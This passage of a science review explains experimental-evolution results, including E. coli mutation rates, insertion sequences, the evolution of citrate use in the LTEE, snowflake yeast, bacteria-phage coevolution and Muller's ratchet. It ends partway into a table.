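Selection to reduce harmful mutations may not explain every return to a lower mutation rate. In *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli*, researchers followed a strain from a urinary tract infection for 1,500 generations. Variants appeared with mutation rates more than 35 times lower, although they still lacked working *mutS*. The researchers think these variants gained fitness through changes that also happened to reduce chemical damage to DNA.

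How strongly selection favors lower mutation rates also depends on the repair defect. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* (Couce and Tenaillon, 2019) found that different defects cause mutations that disrupt proteins to different degrees, depending on a species' DNA composition. In simulations, this could change the advantage of a lower mutation rate tenfold. Populations with equally high rates may therefore evolve lower ones at very different times, or not at all.

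### Mobile DNA that helped and then hindered

Insertion sequences can also produce more variation. These are short stretches of mobile DNA, about 700 to 2,500 letters long, that can copy themselves into new places in a genome, often disrupting genes. By Maddamsetti and Grant's count, these insertions became unusually frequent in Ara−3 and in three of the populations without high point-mutation rates, Ara−5, Ara−6 and Ara+1. Three of the twelve populations had neither a high point-mutation rate nor unusually frequent insertions.

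Early in the experiment, such insertions tended to help. The extreme case is Ara+1, where the element IS*150* went from 5 copies to 40 in 50,000 generations. Consuegra, Gaffé and colleagues (2021), in *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment*, link this expansion to beneficial insertions near the beginning. The expansion later slowed as the element became less active. By then, insertion sequences were involved in about half of all mutations in Ara+1, compared with about 11% in Ara+4.

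Over the longer term, populations with more new insertions had lower fitness. Across the nine populations with usable fitness estimates at 50,000 generations, the correlation was −0.91, and every ten additional insertions were associated with a fitness about 0.08 lower. The correlation was almost as strong among the six populations without high point-mutation rates (−0.88). Ara+1, the least fit population, had by far the most new insertions and so contributes heavily to both results.

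Consuegra and colleagues interpret the pattern to mean that early insertions closed off some routes to further improvement. A correlation among nine populations can't prove this, but the interpretation fits what researchers know about useful mutations in the LTEE. Disabling genes became a less common way to improve as the experiment went on, and cells can rarely recover a gene they have lost.

Insertion sequences also contributed less in hypermutators. In the main lineages, 185 insertion-sequence mutations reached fixation during 384,500 generations at a normal point-mutation rate (0.48 per 1,000 generations), compared with 48 during 215,500 generations at a high one (0.22 per 1,000). This may be because a beneficial insertion in a hypermutator population must compete with many more beneficial point mutations.

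## New abilities and new niches in replay and coexistence experiments

Most of the improvement described so far came from bacteria making better use of glucose. In the LTEE population Ara−3, some cells evolved the ability to use a second food after about 31,000 generations, when fitness was rising only slowly. If a change like this makes new large improvements possible, adaptation could speed up again in a way that could not be predicted from any curve fitted to earlier data.

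### A second food in the flask

In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) explain why the LTEE's medium contains so much citrate. About 10 micromoles per litre would be enough to help the cells take up iron, but the recipe dates from 1950, when microbiologists added far more to improve a technique that used penicillin. Later laboratories kept the recipe, so the flasks hold 1,700 micromoles of citrate per litre and only 139 of glucose. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate contains about twelve times as much carbon.

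Most *E. coli* can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present because they can't bring it into the cell. They have a gene for a suitable transporter, *citT*, but normally use it only without oxygen. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) divides the evolution of a new ability like this into three stages. In potentiation, earlier mutations make the ability possible. In actualisation, one mutation produces it, usually in a weak form. In refinement, later mutations improve it.

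The actualising mutation in Ara−3 duplicated a stretch of DNA that included *citT*, placing one copy of the gene next to the promoter of another gene, *rnk*. A promoter is a DNA sequence that switches on the gene beside it, and this one works when oxygen is present. The cells now made the transporter, but it imports citrate only by exporting succinate or a similar molecule that the cell could have used. Early citrate users consumed only a small part of the citrate each day.

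The most important refining mutation switched on *dctA*, the gene for a transporter that brings the succinate back into the cell. By 33,000 generations, the citrate users could consume all the citrate within a day, and the population had grown several-fold.

### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published the discovery in 2008, along with experiments to find out why citrate use had taken so long to evolve. It might have required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only after earlier changes in the same population. In the first case, clones from any point in the population's history should be equally likely to evolve citrate use, while in the second, later clones should do so more often.

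The researchers restarted evolution from frozen clones in three experiments. In the first, 72 populations evolved with the usual daily transfers, and four produced citrate users. In the other two, they spread cells on plates that offered citrate as a food, and citrate users arose in 5 of 340 cultures and 8 of 2,800. All 17 cases came from clones frozen at 20,000 generations or later. No citrate users arose among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations.

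No citrate-using mutants appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, which implies with 95% confidence that the ancestor produces fewer than one per 2.8 trillion cells. Later clones did evolve citrate use, but only rarely, so both the population's history and luck mattered.

Leon and colleagues then tested what the earlier mutations had changed. They built a single copy of *citT* with the *rnk* promoter, inserted it into the ancestor and 24 evolved strains from Ara−3, and competed each altered strain against a version without the working gene. Along the lineage that eventually evolved citrate use, the effect on fitness changed direction twice:

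| Strains | Effect of switching on *citT* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The first step towards citrate use was probably already slightly helpful in 1988. But a cell with this 1.7% benefit would have had to compete with cells carrying much better mutations, such as the *topA* mutation, which gave a 14.6% benefit. Its lineage would almost certainly have died out before a refining mutation arose. By 29,000 generations, adaptation had slowed so much that a 2.4% benefit was larger than a typical successful mutation's. On this account, the slowdown helped the new ability to evolve.

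In between, the same step was harmful. Leon and colleagues suspect that a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that affects the cell's energy metabolism, made it harmful. All twelve populations acquired *nadR* mutations, which may help explain why the other eleven have not evolved citrate use.

One mutation that later made the step helpful again probably affected *gltA*, the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase. Quandt and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, found that this mutation improved growth on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. Without the mutation, the *citT* duplication is highly harmful to the earliest known citrate user. But once the cells could use citrate well, the mutation became harmful, and further *gltA* mutations reduced its effect.

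Competition for glucose can't explain all the replay results. The citrate plates had little glucose to compete for, yet only the later clones produced citrate users there. So some of the earlier mutations may have made citrate users more likely to arise or to form visible colonies, as well as more likely to survive competition.

### The dispute over how rare citrate use is

Another laboratory obtained citrate users much faster. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, isolated 46 independent mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the rarity of citrate use in the LTEE was an artefact of the experimental conditions.

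In some of their flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, the researchers added a little glucose or glycerol and transferred the cells once a week instead of once a day. The cells used up the added food overnight, then starved for most of the week with citrate available. In the LTEE, cells go without glucose for only about 16 to 18 hours a day. A week in these flasks amounted to only about six generations, so counting generations makes the results look faster than they were. The quickest mutant took 19 days.

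The outcome depended on the strain. At the LTEE's citrate concentration, citrate users arose within nine weeks in 15 of 16 flasks of the laboratory strain K-12, but in only 6 of 12 flasks of the LTEE ancestor. Five of those six flasks contained glycerol, and only one contained glucose, as the LTEE flasks do. Van Hofwegen and colleagues did not try to obtain refined citrate users from the ancestor, which grows poorly on succinate. They sequenced four K-12 mutants and found the same kinds of genetic change as in Ara−3, including extra copies of *citT* and new promoters for it. Strains without *citT* never evolved citrate use.

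Blount and Lenski accepted the data but not the interpretation, in a reply quoted in the Sandwalk blog post *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016). They pointed out that citrate users had sometimes arisen within weeks on citrate plates in their own replays. Faster evolution under different conditions did not change how slow and rare the event was in the LTEE.

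They also rejected Van Hofwegen and colleagues' claim that no new genetic information had evolved because the bacteria had only rearranged existing genes. By that standard, they wrote, a new book would contain no new information because it uses the same letters and words as older ones.

Leon and colleagues' measurements help reconcile the two sets of results. When cells that can't use citrate don't grow at all, even very slow growth on citrate is a great advantage, and side effects, such as a longer delay before growth, hardly matter. In the LTEE, the same mutant must compete every day with cells that are getting better at growing on glucose. The argument has continued, most recently in Minnich and Hovde's *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025).

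The LTEE therefore shows that a population can improve very slowly for thousands of generations while it is a few mutations away from being able to use a large supply of food. The long wait for citrate use does not mean that the trait is inherently difficult for *E. coli* to evolve.

### Types that live side by side

Bacteria can also create new niches by changing the conditions in their flask. In the population Ara−2, two ecotypes diverged after about 6,000 generations. Ecotypes are types that coexist because each does better when it is rare. Researchers call these ones L and S, for their large and small colonies. In 2000, Daniel Rozen and Lenski reported that L grows faster on glucose, while S makes better use of by-products that other cells release.

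S becomes more common when it is rare, because it has plenty of by-products to itself. Once it is common, its cells compete with one another for the by-products and its share falls. Suppose S gains 10% a day on L when it makes up 10% of the population, but loses 10% a day when it makes up 70%. If its advantage falls steadily between those points, its share will settle at 40%. Lenski had kept glucose low to limit this kind of frequency dependence.

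Good and colleagues found such coexistence in at least nine of the twelve LTEE populations. McDonald suggests this could be one reason adaptation continues for so long. As one type evolves, it changes what it consumes and releases, which alters the conditions for the others and may make new mutations useful.

Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues (2023) tested how the split in Ara−2 changed the effects of mutations. According to their abstract on The LTEE, they grew libraries of gene disruptions in L, S and their ancestor under many conditions and in different mixtures. The effect of disrupting a given gene was hard to predict from one strain or mixture to another, but the overall statistical patterns were similar. The second ecotype therefore seems to have changed which disruptions helped without greatly changing the overall supply of helpful ones. Like the results from the other libraries, this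 one covers only gene disruptions.

A niche can also fill again after its occupant disappears. In a later experiment listed on The LTEE, researchers separated the two ecotypes and let each evolve alone. The isolated bacteria repeatedly split into two coexisting types. The new type resembled the missing one in several growth traits but differed in others, such as how well it survived after the food ran out.

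Citrate use created another such niche. The citrate users released succinate and similar molecules, and cells that could not use citrate survived on these and on glucose. The two groups coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the non-users died out. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) expected to find that a better citrate user had displaced them. They restarted the population from two frozen samples, one from within 500 generations of the extinction, and ran 20 copies of each for 500 generations. The non-users survived in every copy and could reinvade the population that had lost them. The researchers concluded that an accidental disturbance in the laboratory had probably caused the extinction.

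Coexisting types can evolve much faster when the environment has distinct places to live. In 1998, Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in tubes of rich broth. In tubes left standing, one founding type evolved into several within days. Some grew throughout the liquid, some formed a mat at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful, and others lived near the bottom. Most could increase when rare. This diversity did not evolve when the researchers shook the tubes, which made conditions the same throughout. The LTEE's shaken flasks and scarce glucose therefore probably make new niches rarer than elsewhere.

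### Whether a new niche restarts fast adaptation

Blount and colleagues started 24 populations from citrate users frozen at 33,000 generations to find out how bacteria adapt to a new food. Twelve evolved for 2,500 generations with citrate as their only food, and the other twelve evolved in the LTEE's usual medium, which contains both glucose and citrate.

The founders grew so poorly on citrate alone that they could not finish growing within 48 hours, so the first transfer came after 72 hours and the next seven at 48-hour intervals. After that, the populations could keep up with daily transfers. By the end, all twelve grew faster on citrate and started growing much sooner after each transfer. Their growth rate on glucose changed little.

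Their genomes also changed quickly. After 2,500 generations, a typical genome from the citrate-only medium had 19.5 new mutations, compared with 13.7 in the mixed medium. The difference came mainly from mutations that altered proteins and from insertions of mobile DNA. Mutations that left proteins unchanged were about equally rare in both media, so Blount and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to stronger selection in the citrate-only medium. The LTEE populations needed about 5,000 generations to collect a similar number of mutations, but that comparison is less informative because mobile DNA was unusually active in the citrate users.

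In the citrate-only medium, bacteria whose ancestors had spent 33,000 generations adapting to the LTEE's flasks could again gain as much from one change as the original ancestor had from many. Three of the twelve sequenced citrate-only genomes had between 28 and 59 copies of a region containing *maeA*, a gene involved in using citrate. When the researchers gave two of the founders extra *maeA* activity, fitness in this medium rose by about 28%, the same total gain that the power law fitted to the LTEE gives for its first 2,500 generations. The evolved cells probably gained less, because copying and using so much extra DNA lowers fitness.

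Direct measurements of fitness were much less clear. In one-day competitions on citrate alone, eight of the twelve citrate-only populations had higher average fitness than their founders, but repeated measurements varied so widely that only two of these gains were convincing. Single clones gave more consistent results, and two of them were substantially less fit than their founders in the medium where they had evolved.

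These results are hard to reconcile with the faster growth. One possible explanation is that the populations had split into interacting types, some of which lived on by-products or dead cells and did poorly when grown with different bacteria. Blount and colleagues also suggest that small differences in conditions had unusually large effects on growth.

The citrate users also died at a high rate, and nearly 20,000 generations in the LTEE had not solved the problem. After a day in the usual medium, about 11% of the LTEE ancestor's cells were dead, compared with 30% for a citrate user from generation 33,000 and 40% for one from generation 50,000. One clone that had evolved on citrate alone had 53% dead cells in that medium, compared with 33% for its founder.

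The experiment supports the idea that bacteria change rapidly again after entering a new niche, where large benefits are available and growth improves quickly. It does not show that overall fitness rose as fast as it had at the start of the LTEE. The new ability also caused lasting problems, so the bacteria could enter the niche without becoming well adapted to it.

Ara−3 became a hypermutator soon after the citrate users took over, which fits the idea that citrate made large benefits available again and set off a fresh burst of adaptation. But this happened only once, and other populations became hypermutators without using citrate.

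### Gains that competition with the ancestor misses

Competition against the ancestor is a poor way to measure adaptation to a new food. The ancestor doesn't grow in a medium with only citrate, so the denominator of relative fitness is zero. Blount and colleagues therefore had to use citrate users as the reference competitors.

The problem remains when glucose is present. Suppose the ancestor doubles six times in a day, all on glucose, while a citrate user doubles six times on glucose and twice more on citrate. The citrate user's relative fitness is 8/6, or 1.33. If one of its descendants consumes citrate twice as fast, the descendant still runs out after two extra doublings, so its fitness against the ancestor remains 1.33. But in competition with its parent, it would take most of the citrate and could soon replace the parent. Competition with the ancestor doesn't measure this improvement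 because the ancestor doesn't compete for citrate.

Relative fitness also does not measure changes in the size of the whole population. When citrate users replaced most of the other cells in Ara−3, the flask held several times as many bacteria as before, but a competition between two equally good citrate users would still give a relative fitness of 1.

Frequency dependence adds a further complication. A mutation may help S compete with the current form of L but make no difference against the ancestor, which releases different by-products. Researchers could measure this gain by competing successive generations of S against one another with L present, but the result would apply only to that mixture.

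Lenski and colleagues' fitness test of the LTEE populations at 60,000 generations left out the two best-studied cases of new niches: Ara−3, with its citrate users, and Ara−2, with its L and S ecotypes. The published fitness curve therefore can't show whether these populations had a renewed period of fast adaptation. Including them might raise or lower the average gain.

### Yeast that evolved into visible clusters

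In another long experiment, researchers deliberately select for yeast that grows in clusters. In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported that single-celled yeast had evolved into clusters within 60 days. Each day, they let the yeast settle in a tube and kept the cells that sank fastest, which favoured clusters because larger groups sink faster. The clusters, known as snowflake yeast, form because new cells stay attached to their parents. When a branch breaks off, it grows into another cluster.

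The group then began the Multicellularity Long-Term Evolution Experiment. Bozdag and colleagues (2023) reported its first 600 daily transfers, or about 3,000 generations. In five populations that could not use oxygen, clusters became about 20,000 times as large, big enough to see without a microscope. Their cells became longer, and their branches became entangled, which made the clusters much harder to break. Populations that used oxygen remained microscopic, probably because oxygen does not reach the inside of a large cluster, so its inner cells grow more slowly.

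In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (2025), Tong and colleagues traced part of this change to an early doubling of the whole genome. The founding yeast had two sets of chromosomes. Yeast with four sets evolved in ten populations within the first 50 days and persisted for the next 950 days, or nearly 5,000 generations. This was surprising because yeast with four sets usually loses the extra chromosomes in laboratory experiments.

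Tong and colleagues made yeast with four sets of chromosomes from the founder to test whether doubling the genome was itself useful. The doubling immediately produced larger, longer cells and therefore larger clusters, which sank faster. When they selected for small clusters instead, yeast with fewer chromosomes evolved, so the advantage of large size had evidently preserved the extra sets. The doubled genome also made later changes possible, including gains and losses of individual chromosomes that contributed to the visible clusters.

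The snowflake yeast experiment shows that a population under selection for a new trait can keep changing dramatically for thousands of generations, and that an early mutation can make further large changes possible. But the 20,000-fold increase in size doesn't mean that fitness increased 20,000-fold. Daily selection for fast sinking favored larger size, and the size measurements alone can't show whether each further increase brought a smaller advantage.

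## Coevolution experiments with hosts and parasites

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers kept conditions the same, so a problem the organisms had solved stayed solved. But when a host becomes resistant to a parasite that is also evolving, parasites that can overcome the resistance gain an advantage and spread, which gives the host a new problem. Biologists call this process antagonistic coevolution.

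Most laboratory studies of host-parasite coevolution use bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. A phage attaches to a particular molecule on a cell's surface, puts its genes inside and uses the cell to make copies of itself, usually killing the cell. A bacterium can become resistant by changing or losing the molecule, and phages can respond by changing the parts that attach.

Suppose phages kill 90% of the susceptible bacteria in a flask each day. A resistant mutant then leaves ten times as many descendants as a susceptible cell, which is equivalent to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 extra doublings a day. The 5.1% that LTEE populations gained between generations 40,000 and 60,000 is equivalent to about a third of a doubling a day. Once every cell is resistant, resistance gives none of them an advantage over the others. But if the phages evolve a way around it, the next resistance mutation again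 provides 3.3 extra doublings a day. Large benefits can keep reappearing for as long as both sides can respond, whereas in a constant environment the mutations with the largest benefits tend to spread first, leaving smaller ones.

Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that species keep one another evolving in this way. Biologists call the idea the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

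### Testing parasites against hosts from other times

If phages and bacteria are both improving, the phages may infect the same share of the bacteria around them throughout an experiment. Researchers detect the improvement with a time-shift assay. They freeze samples of hosts and parasites during the experiment, then test parasites from one date against hosts from their past, present and future.

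The assay can distinguish two kinds of coevolution. In an arms race, parasites evolve to infect a growing range of hosts, and hosts evolve to resist a growing range of parasites. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a 2025 review, describes the result as a hierarchy, in which each new type keeps the abilities of earlier types and adds to them. Under fluctuating selection, parasites adapt to whichever hosts are common and lose the ability to infect hosts that used to be common. Rare hosts then do well and become common in turn.

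The invented figures below give the percentage of bacteria that phages can infect in each case.

| | Bacteria from day 10 | Bacteria from day 20 | Bacteria from day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race: phages from day 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Arms race: phages from day 20 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Arms race: phages from day 30 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Fluctuating selection: phages from day 10 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Fluctuating selection: phages from day 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
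| Fluctuating selection: phages from day 30 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

In both cases, phages infect 50% of the bacteria from their own day, so testing them only against those bacteria would show no change. In the arms race, however, the day-30 phages infect an average of 70% across the three samples of bacteria, compared with 30% for the day-10 phages, so they have become better at infecting bacteria in general. Under fluctuating selection, every sample of phages averages 50%. The day-30 phages infect many of the day-20 bacteria, but fewer of the day-10 bacteria than the day-10 phages do.

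The two cases would look alike if samples were taken only on days 10 and 20, because the later phages do better than the earlier ones against both samples of bacteria. According to *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, this is why fluctuating selection can look like steady escalation over short periods. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it runs long enough for old types to become common again, or at least for resistance to them to disappear.

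Arms races are the more common finding in laboratory experiments with phages, but this may not hold in nature. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes a study of bacteria on horse chestnut leaves. Phages were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse with those from four months earlier, which fits fluctuating selection.

### Arms races that stop and arms races that slow

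In early experiments with *E. coli* and phages, coevolution soon stopped. According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, most experiments went through between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a full cycle is the evolution of resistance followed by the evolution of phages that overcome it. Coevolution ended when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phages could not overcome. Lenski and Bruce Levin argued that this happened because a bacterium can alter or lose a surface molecule through many different mutations, while few mutations let a phage attach to the altered cell.

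In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported much longer coevolution between the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2. They tested bacteria and phages from different times against each other. According to *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, the bacteria became resistant to a widening range of phages, and the phages became able to infect a widening range of bacteria. Several later studies with the same two species also found this kind of arms race.

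The arms race slowed when the experiment ran for longer. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011) followed the two species for about 400 bacterial generations. Resistance and infectivity rose at first, then levelled off at intermediate values. Selection for and against particular types continued throughout and became more important as the arms race slowed.

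Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a tradeoff between being a generalist and growing quickly. Bacteria that resist many phages grow more slowly than the ancestor, and phages that infect many bacteria also grow less well. Each further gain in resistance or infectivity therefore has to bring enough benefit to outweigh a larger reduction in growth. Some populations contained phages that could infect every host tested, or bacteria that could resist every phage, but these types did not take over, so the slowdown was not simply due to a lack of useful mutations.

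The evolving opponent thus kept evolution going, but resistance and infectivity did not keep rising. A time-shift assay from the first few weeks would have supported a forecast of continued escalation. Early data from the LTEE were also misleading, but they suggested a plateau that did not occur.

The point at which an arms race slows also depends on the environment. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) grew the same kinds of bacteria and phages with different amounts of food in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*. More food shifted coevolution from fluctuating selection towards an arms race. Selection also fluctuated in an experiment in soil, where food is scarcer than in laboratory broth. Resistance probably reduces the bacteria's fitness more when food is short.

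Coevolution can also end with one side dying out. *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations* (Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison, 2016) reports that the phage Φ2 was more likely to die out when the researchers mixed the cultures or gave the bacteria little food. With little food, phages tended to die out where the bacteria had evolved high resistance. Once the phages are gone, the bacteria no longer face an evolving opponent.

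### Phages facing a fixed or an evolving host

Measuring how much an evolving opponent speeds up evolution requires a comparison in which the opponent stays the same. Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010) made this comparison with *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*. They started twelve cultures with identical bacteria and phages, and transferred 1% of each culture to fresh broth every two days, twelve times in all.

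In six cultures, the researchers transferred bacteria and phages to new broth together, so both could evolve. In the other six, they killed the bacteria with chloroform at each transfer, kept the phages and added 10 million fresh cells of the original strain, so the phages could keep evolving but the bacteria started over each time.

At the end, Paterson and colleagues sequenced the phages and calculated each population's genetic distance from the original phage. This distance depends on how many sites had mutated and how common each mutation was. They used only mutations that change proteins, since there were very few others.

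| Measure | Evolving host | Fixed host |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic distance from the original phage | 22.7 | 11.1 |
| Sites with mutations, average per population | 52.8 | 37.5 |
| Share of genetic variation that lay between populations | 45% | 6% |

Phages evolving alongside an evolving host came to differ from the original phage about twice as much as phages with a fixed host did. They also diverged from one another, whereas the phages with a fixed host evolved in much the same way in every culture.

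Most of the extra change was in genes that affect how the phage attaches to a cell. In the gene for the tail fibre, which makes the first contact, the genetic distance was 10.9 with an evolving host and 4.5 with a fixed one. This gene and three others, whose proteins are probably involved in attachment, account for more than four-fifths of the overall difference between the two groups. Most other genes changed by similar amounts in both. This pattern suggests that selection favoured phages that could infect resistant bacteria. If the coevolving phages had simply reproduced faster or made more copying errors, the whole genome should have changed faster. Phage numbers were also similar in the two groups.

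Phages with an evolving host could infect some of the bacteria from the coevolving cultures, whereas those with a fixed host could infect none. Which bacteria the first group could infect varied from population to population.

These results show that an opponent's evolution accelerated genetic change over 24 days, but not whether it prevented a slowdown, because the researchers sequenced the phages only at the end. The fixed-host phages might have accumulated most of their changes in the first week and then almost stopped, or continued to change at a steady rate.

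Coevolution speeds up genetic change in other systems as well. In *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ* (2011), Kashiwagi and Yomo grew *E. coli* with a phage whose genome is RNA instead of DNA. The two coexisted for 54 days, and the phage accumulated mutations about three times as fast as it did without a coevolving host. Bacteria also evolve faster with phages than without them, and McDonald notes that the rate increases with the number of phage types in the culture.

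### Six months of steady change

A much longer experiment tracked a phage whose hosts could not evolve in response to it. Wichman, Millstein and Bull (2005), in *Adaptive Molecular Evolution for 13,000 Phage Generations*, grew φX174, a phage with one of the smallest known DNA genomes, on *E. coli* for 180 days. Bacteria grew in one tube and flowed continuously into a second, where they met the phages. Every two days the researchers restarted the apparatus with phages filtered to remove any resistant bacteria.

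After a slow first 20 days, the phage acquired new mutations at a nearly constant rate, with an overall average of about 11 every 20 days in a genome of 5,386 letters. Several lines of evidence suggested that most of these mutations were beneficial, including many that did not change the phage's proteins. Wichman and colleagues did not expect such a steady rate in a constant environment and concluded that the environment was changing because each phage was competing with other evolving phages. Phages greatly outnumbered bacteria in the second tube, so several often infected the same cell and competed to have their own DNA copied and packaged.

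Related experiments give this explanation some support. *Selection Affects Genes Involved in Replication during Long-Term Evolution in Experimental Populations* (Brown, Millstein and colleagues, 2013) compared four phage populations over 50 days. Two grew on *E. coli* at 37°C, conditions to which the phage was already well adapted. The other two grew on *Salmonella* at 43.5°C, where the original phage reproduced less than half as fast. The populations in the harsher conditions evolved faster at first, but the rates later became about the same. Mutations that appeared in both environments were in or near genes involved in copying and packaging DNA, as expected if phages were competing inside cells.

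The evidence is still indirect. *Experimental evolution of viruses* (Wichman and Brown, 2010) lists 58 φX174 populations from ten experiments, and only one of them ran for 180 days. A matching 180-day population in which phages rarely shared a cell would test the explanation more directly, but none of these studies ran one.

Steady genetic change does not require an evolving opponent, and it can accompany shrinking fitness gains, as it did in the LTEE. The φX174 mutation counts therefore can't show whether the phages of day 180 were much better than those of day 90. Only competitions between phages from different days could measure that. Even if the phages kept beating their recent ancestors, this would guarantee progress only if fitness is transitive.

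### A new way into the cell

Coevolution sometimes leads to a clear gain in ability. In 2012, Justin Meyer and colleagues reported an experiment with *E. coli* and the phage lambda. Lambda normally attaches to LamB, a protein the bacteria use to take in certain sugars. The bacteria evolved to make much less LamB. In 24 of 96 cultures, the phages then evolved the ability to attach to a different protein, OmpF.

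The new ability required four mutations in the phage protein that attaches to the cell. Selection could favour some of them before the phage could use OmpF, because they also improved attachment to LamB, which had become scarce. The host's defence thus helped the phage evolve a new way to infect it, since the intermediate mutations might have brought little benefit if LamB had stayed plentiful.

Some other defensive mutations in the bacteria prevented the phages from evolving to use OmpF. As with citrate use in the LTEE, whether a new ability evolved depended on which mutations had come first, but here some of the important mutations were in another species.

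### Faster mutation without faster growth

Coevolution can also favour hypermutators. Pál, Maciá and colleagues (2007), in *Coevolution with viruses drives the evolution of bacterial mutation rates*, grew *P. fluorescens* with and without phages. In fewer than 200 generations, a quarter of the populations with phages evolved mutation rates 10 to 100 times higher, while none of the populations without phages did. The hypermutators were also more likely to drive their phages extinct. Phages keep making new resistance mutations valuable, which gives broken DNA repair genes more chances to hitchhike with them.

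In *Coevolution with bacteriophages drives genome-wide host evolution*, Scanlan, Hall and colleagues (2015) examined what bacteria had gained after about 400 generations of evolving with phages. They took one clone from each of twelve populations, six that had evolved with phages and six that had evolved alone. They sequenced each clone and competed it against the ancestor with no phages present.

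| Average per clone | With phages | Without phages |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations that change proteins | 50 | 4.3 |
| Growth advantage over the ancestor when phages are absent | None | About 25% |
| Clones with a mutation rate at least ten times the ancestor's | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The coevolved bacteria had more than ten times as many mutations, but they grew measurably no better in the broth than their ancestor. They had gained resistance to many of the coevolved phages, whereas the bacteria that had evolved alone remained susceptible to every phage tested. Whether the coevolved bacteria had improved therefore depends on the environment, because they would easily outcompete their ancestor in a flask full of phages but only match it in a flask without any.

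Many of the 50 mutations probably did not help even against phages. The one coevolved clone with a normal mutation rate had about as many mutations as the clones that evolved alone, so most of the excess came from hypermutators. Some of the mutations altered the cell-surface molecules that Φ2 probably uses to attach, but most of the mutated genes whose functions Scanlan and colleagues could classify had no obvious connection with resistance.

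The coevolved bacteria also mostly lacked the mutations that seemed to help bacteria grow when they evolved alone. In the bacteria that evolved alone, about two-thirds of the mutations were in just five places in the genome, which suggests that selection strongly favoured them. In the coevolved bacteria, resistance mutations may have repeatedly outcompeted growth mutations before these could spread. Or growth mutations may no longer help a cell that carries resistance mutations.

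To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers took bacteria that had already acquired the growth mutations and exposed them to phages for 70 generations. If the coevolved bacteria had merely lacked the time or opportunity to acquire those mutations, bacteria that already had them should have kept an advantage. But when the researchers measured fitness without phages, these bacteria did no better than ancestral bacteria that had also evolved with phages for 70 generations. This points to negative epistasis between resistance and growth mutations, although with six populations in each group, the experiment could have missed a small remaining benefit.

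Bacteria that had coevolved with phages for 400 generations showed no increase in fitness after another 70 generations without them. That may have been too short a time for the bacteria to recover, but resistance that was no longer useful was evidently still reducing their growth.

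## Bottleneck experiments and Muller's ratchet

A population can get steadily less fit in the conditions it lives in if it is so small that chance outweighs selection. In 1964, the geneticist Hermann Muller described one way this happens, now called Muller's ratchet. The members of a small asexual population with the fewest harmful mutations die out by chance, so harmful mutations build up irreversibly.

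### How the ratchet turns

Suppose each harmful mutation lowers fitness by the same proportion, *s*, and each offspring acquires an average of *U* new ones. In a large population, selection removes harmful mutations as fast as they arise, and individuals carry an average of *U*/*s* of them. In a population of *N*, the expected number of individuals with none is

*n*₀ = *N* e^(−*U*/*s*)

With *U* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.02, the average individual carries five harmful mutations, and about 0.67% of individuals carry none. Mutation-free individuals leave about 10.5% more offspring than average, but only about 90.5% of those offspring are also mutation-free, so this share stays constant. A population of 1,000 therefore has about seven mutation-free members, and a population of a million has about 6,700.

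Seven individuals can easily all fail to leave mutation-free offspring within a few generations. The least-mutated members then carry one harmful mutation each. Only a mutation that exactly reverses the damage could recreate the mutation-free type, and such reversals are rare. The group with one mutation also shrinks to about seven and eventually disappears. Biologists call each loss a click of the ratchet. Every click multiplies fitness by 0.98, so ten clicks lower it by about 18%. With perfect copying, *U* would be zero and the ratchet could not turn.

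According to *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2012), the ratchet's rate depends on the size of the least-mutated group, *n*₀, multiplied by *s*. Chance takes roughly *n*₀ generations to eliminate the group, while selection takes roughly 1/*s* generations to restore it to its usual size. If *n*₀ is much smaller than 1/*s*, the group is usually lost before selection can restore it, so the ratchet clicks often.

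| Population size *N* | Harmful mutations per offspring *U* | Cost of each *s* | Expected mutation-free members *n*₀ | *n*₀ × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
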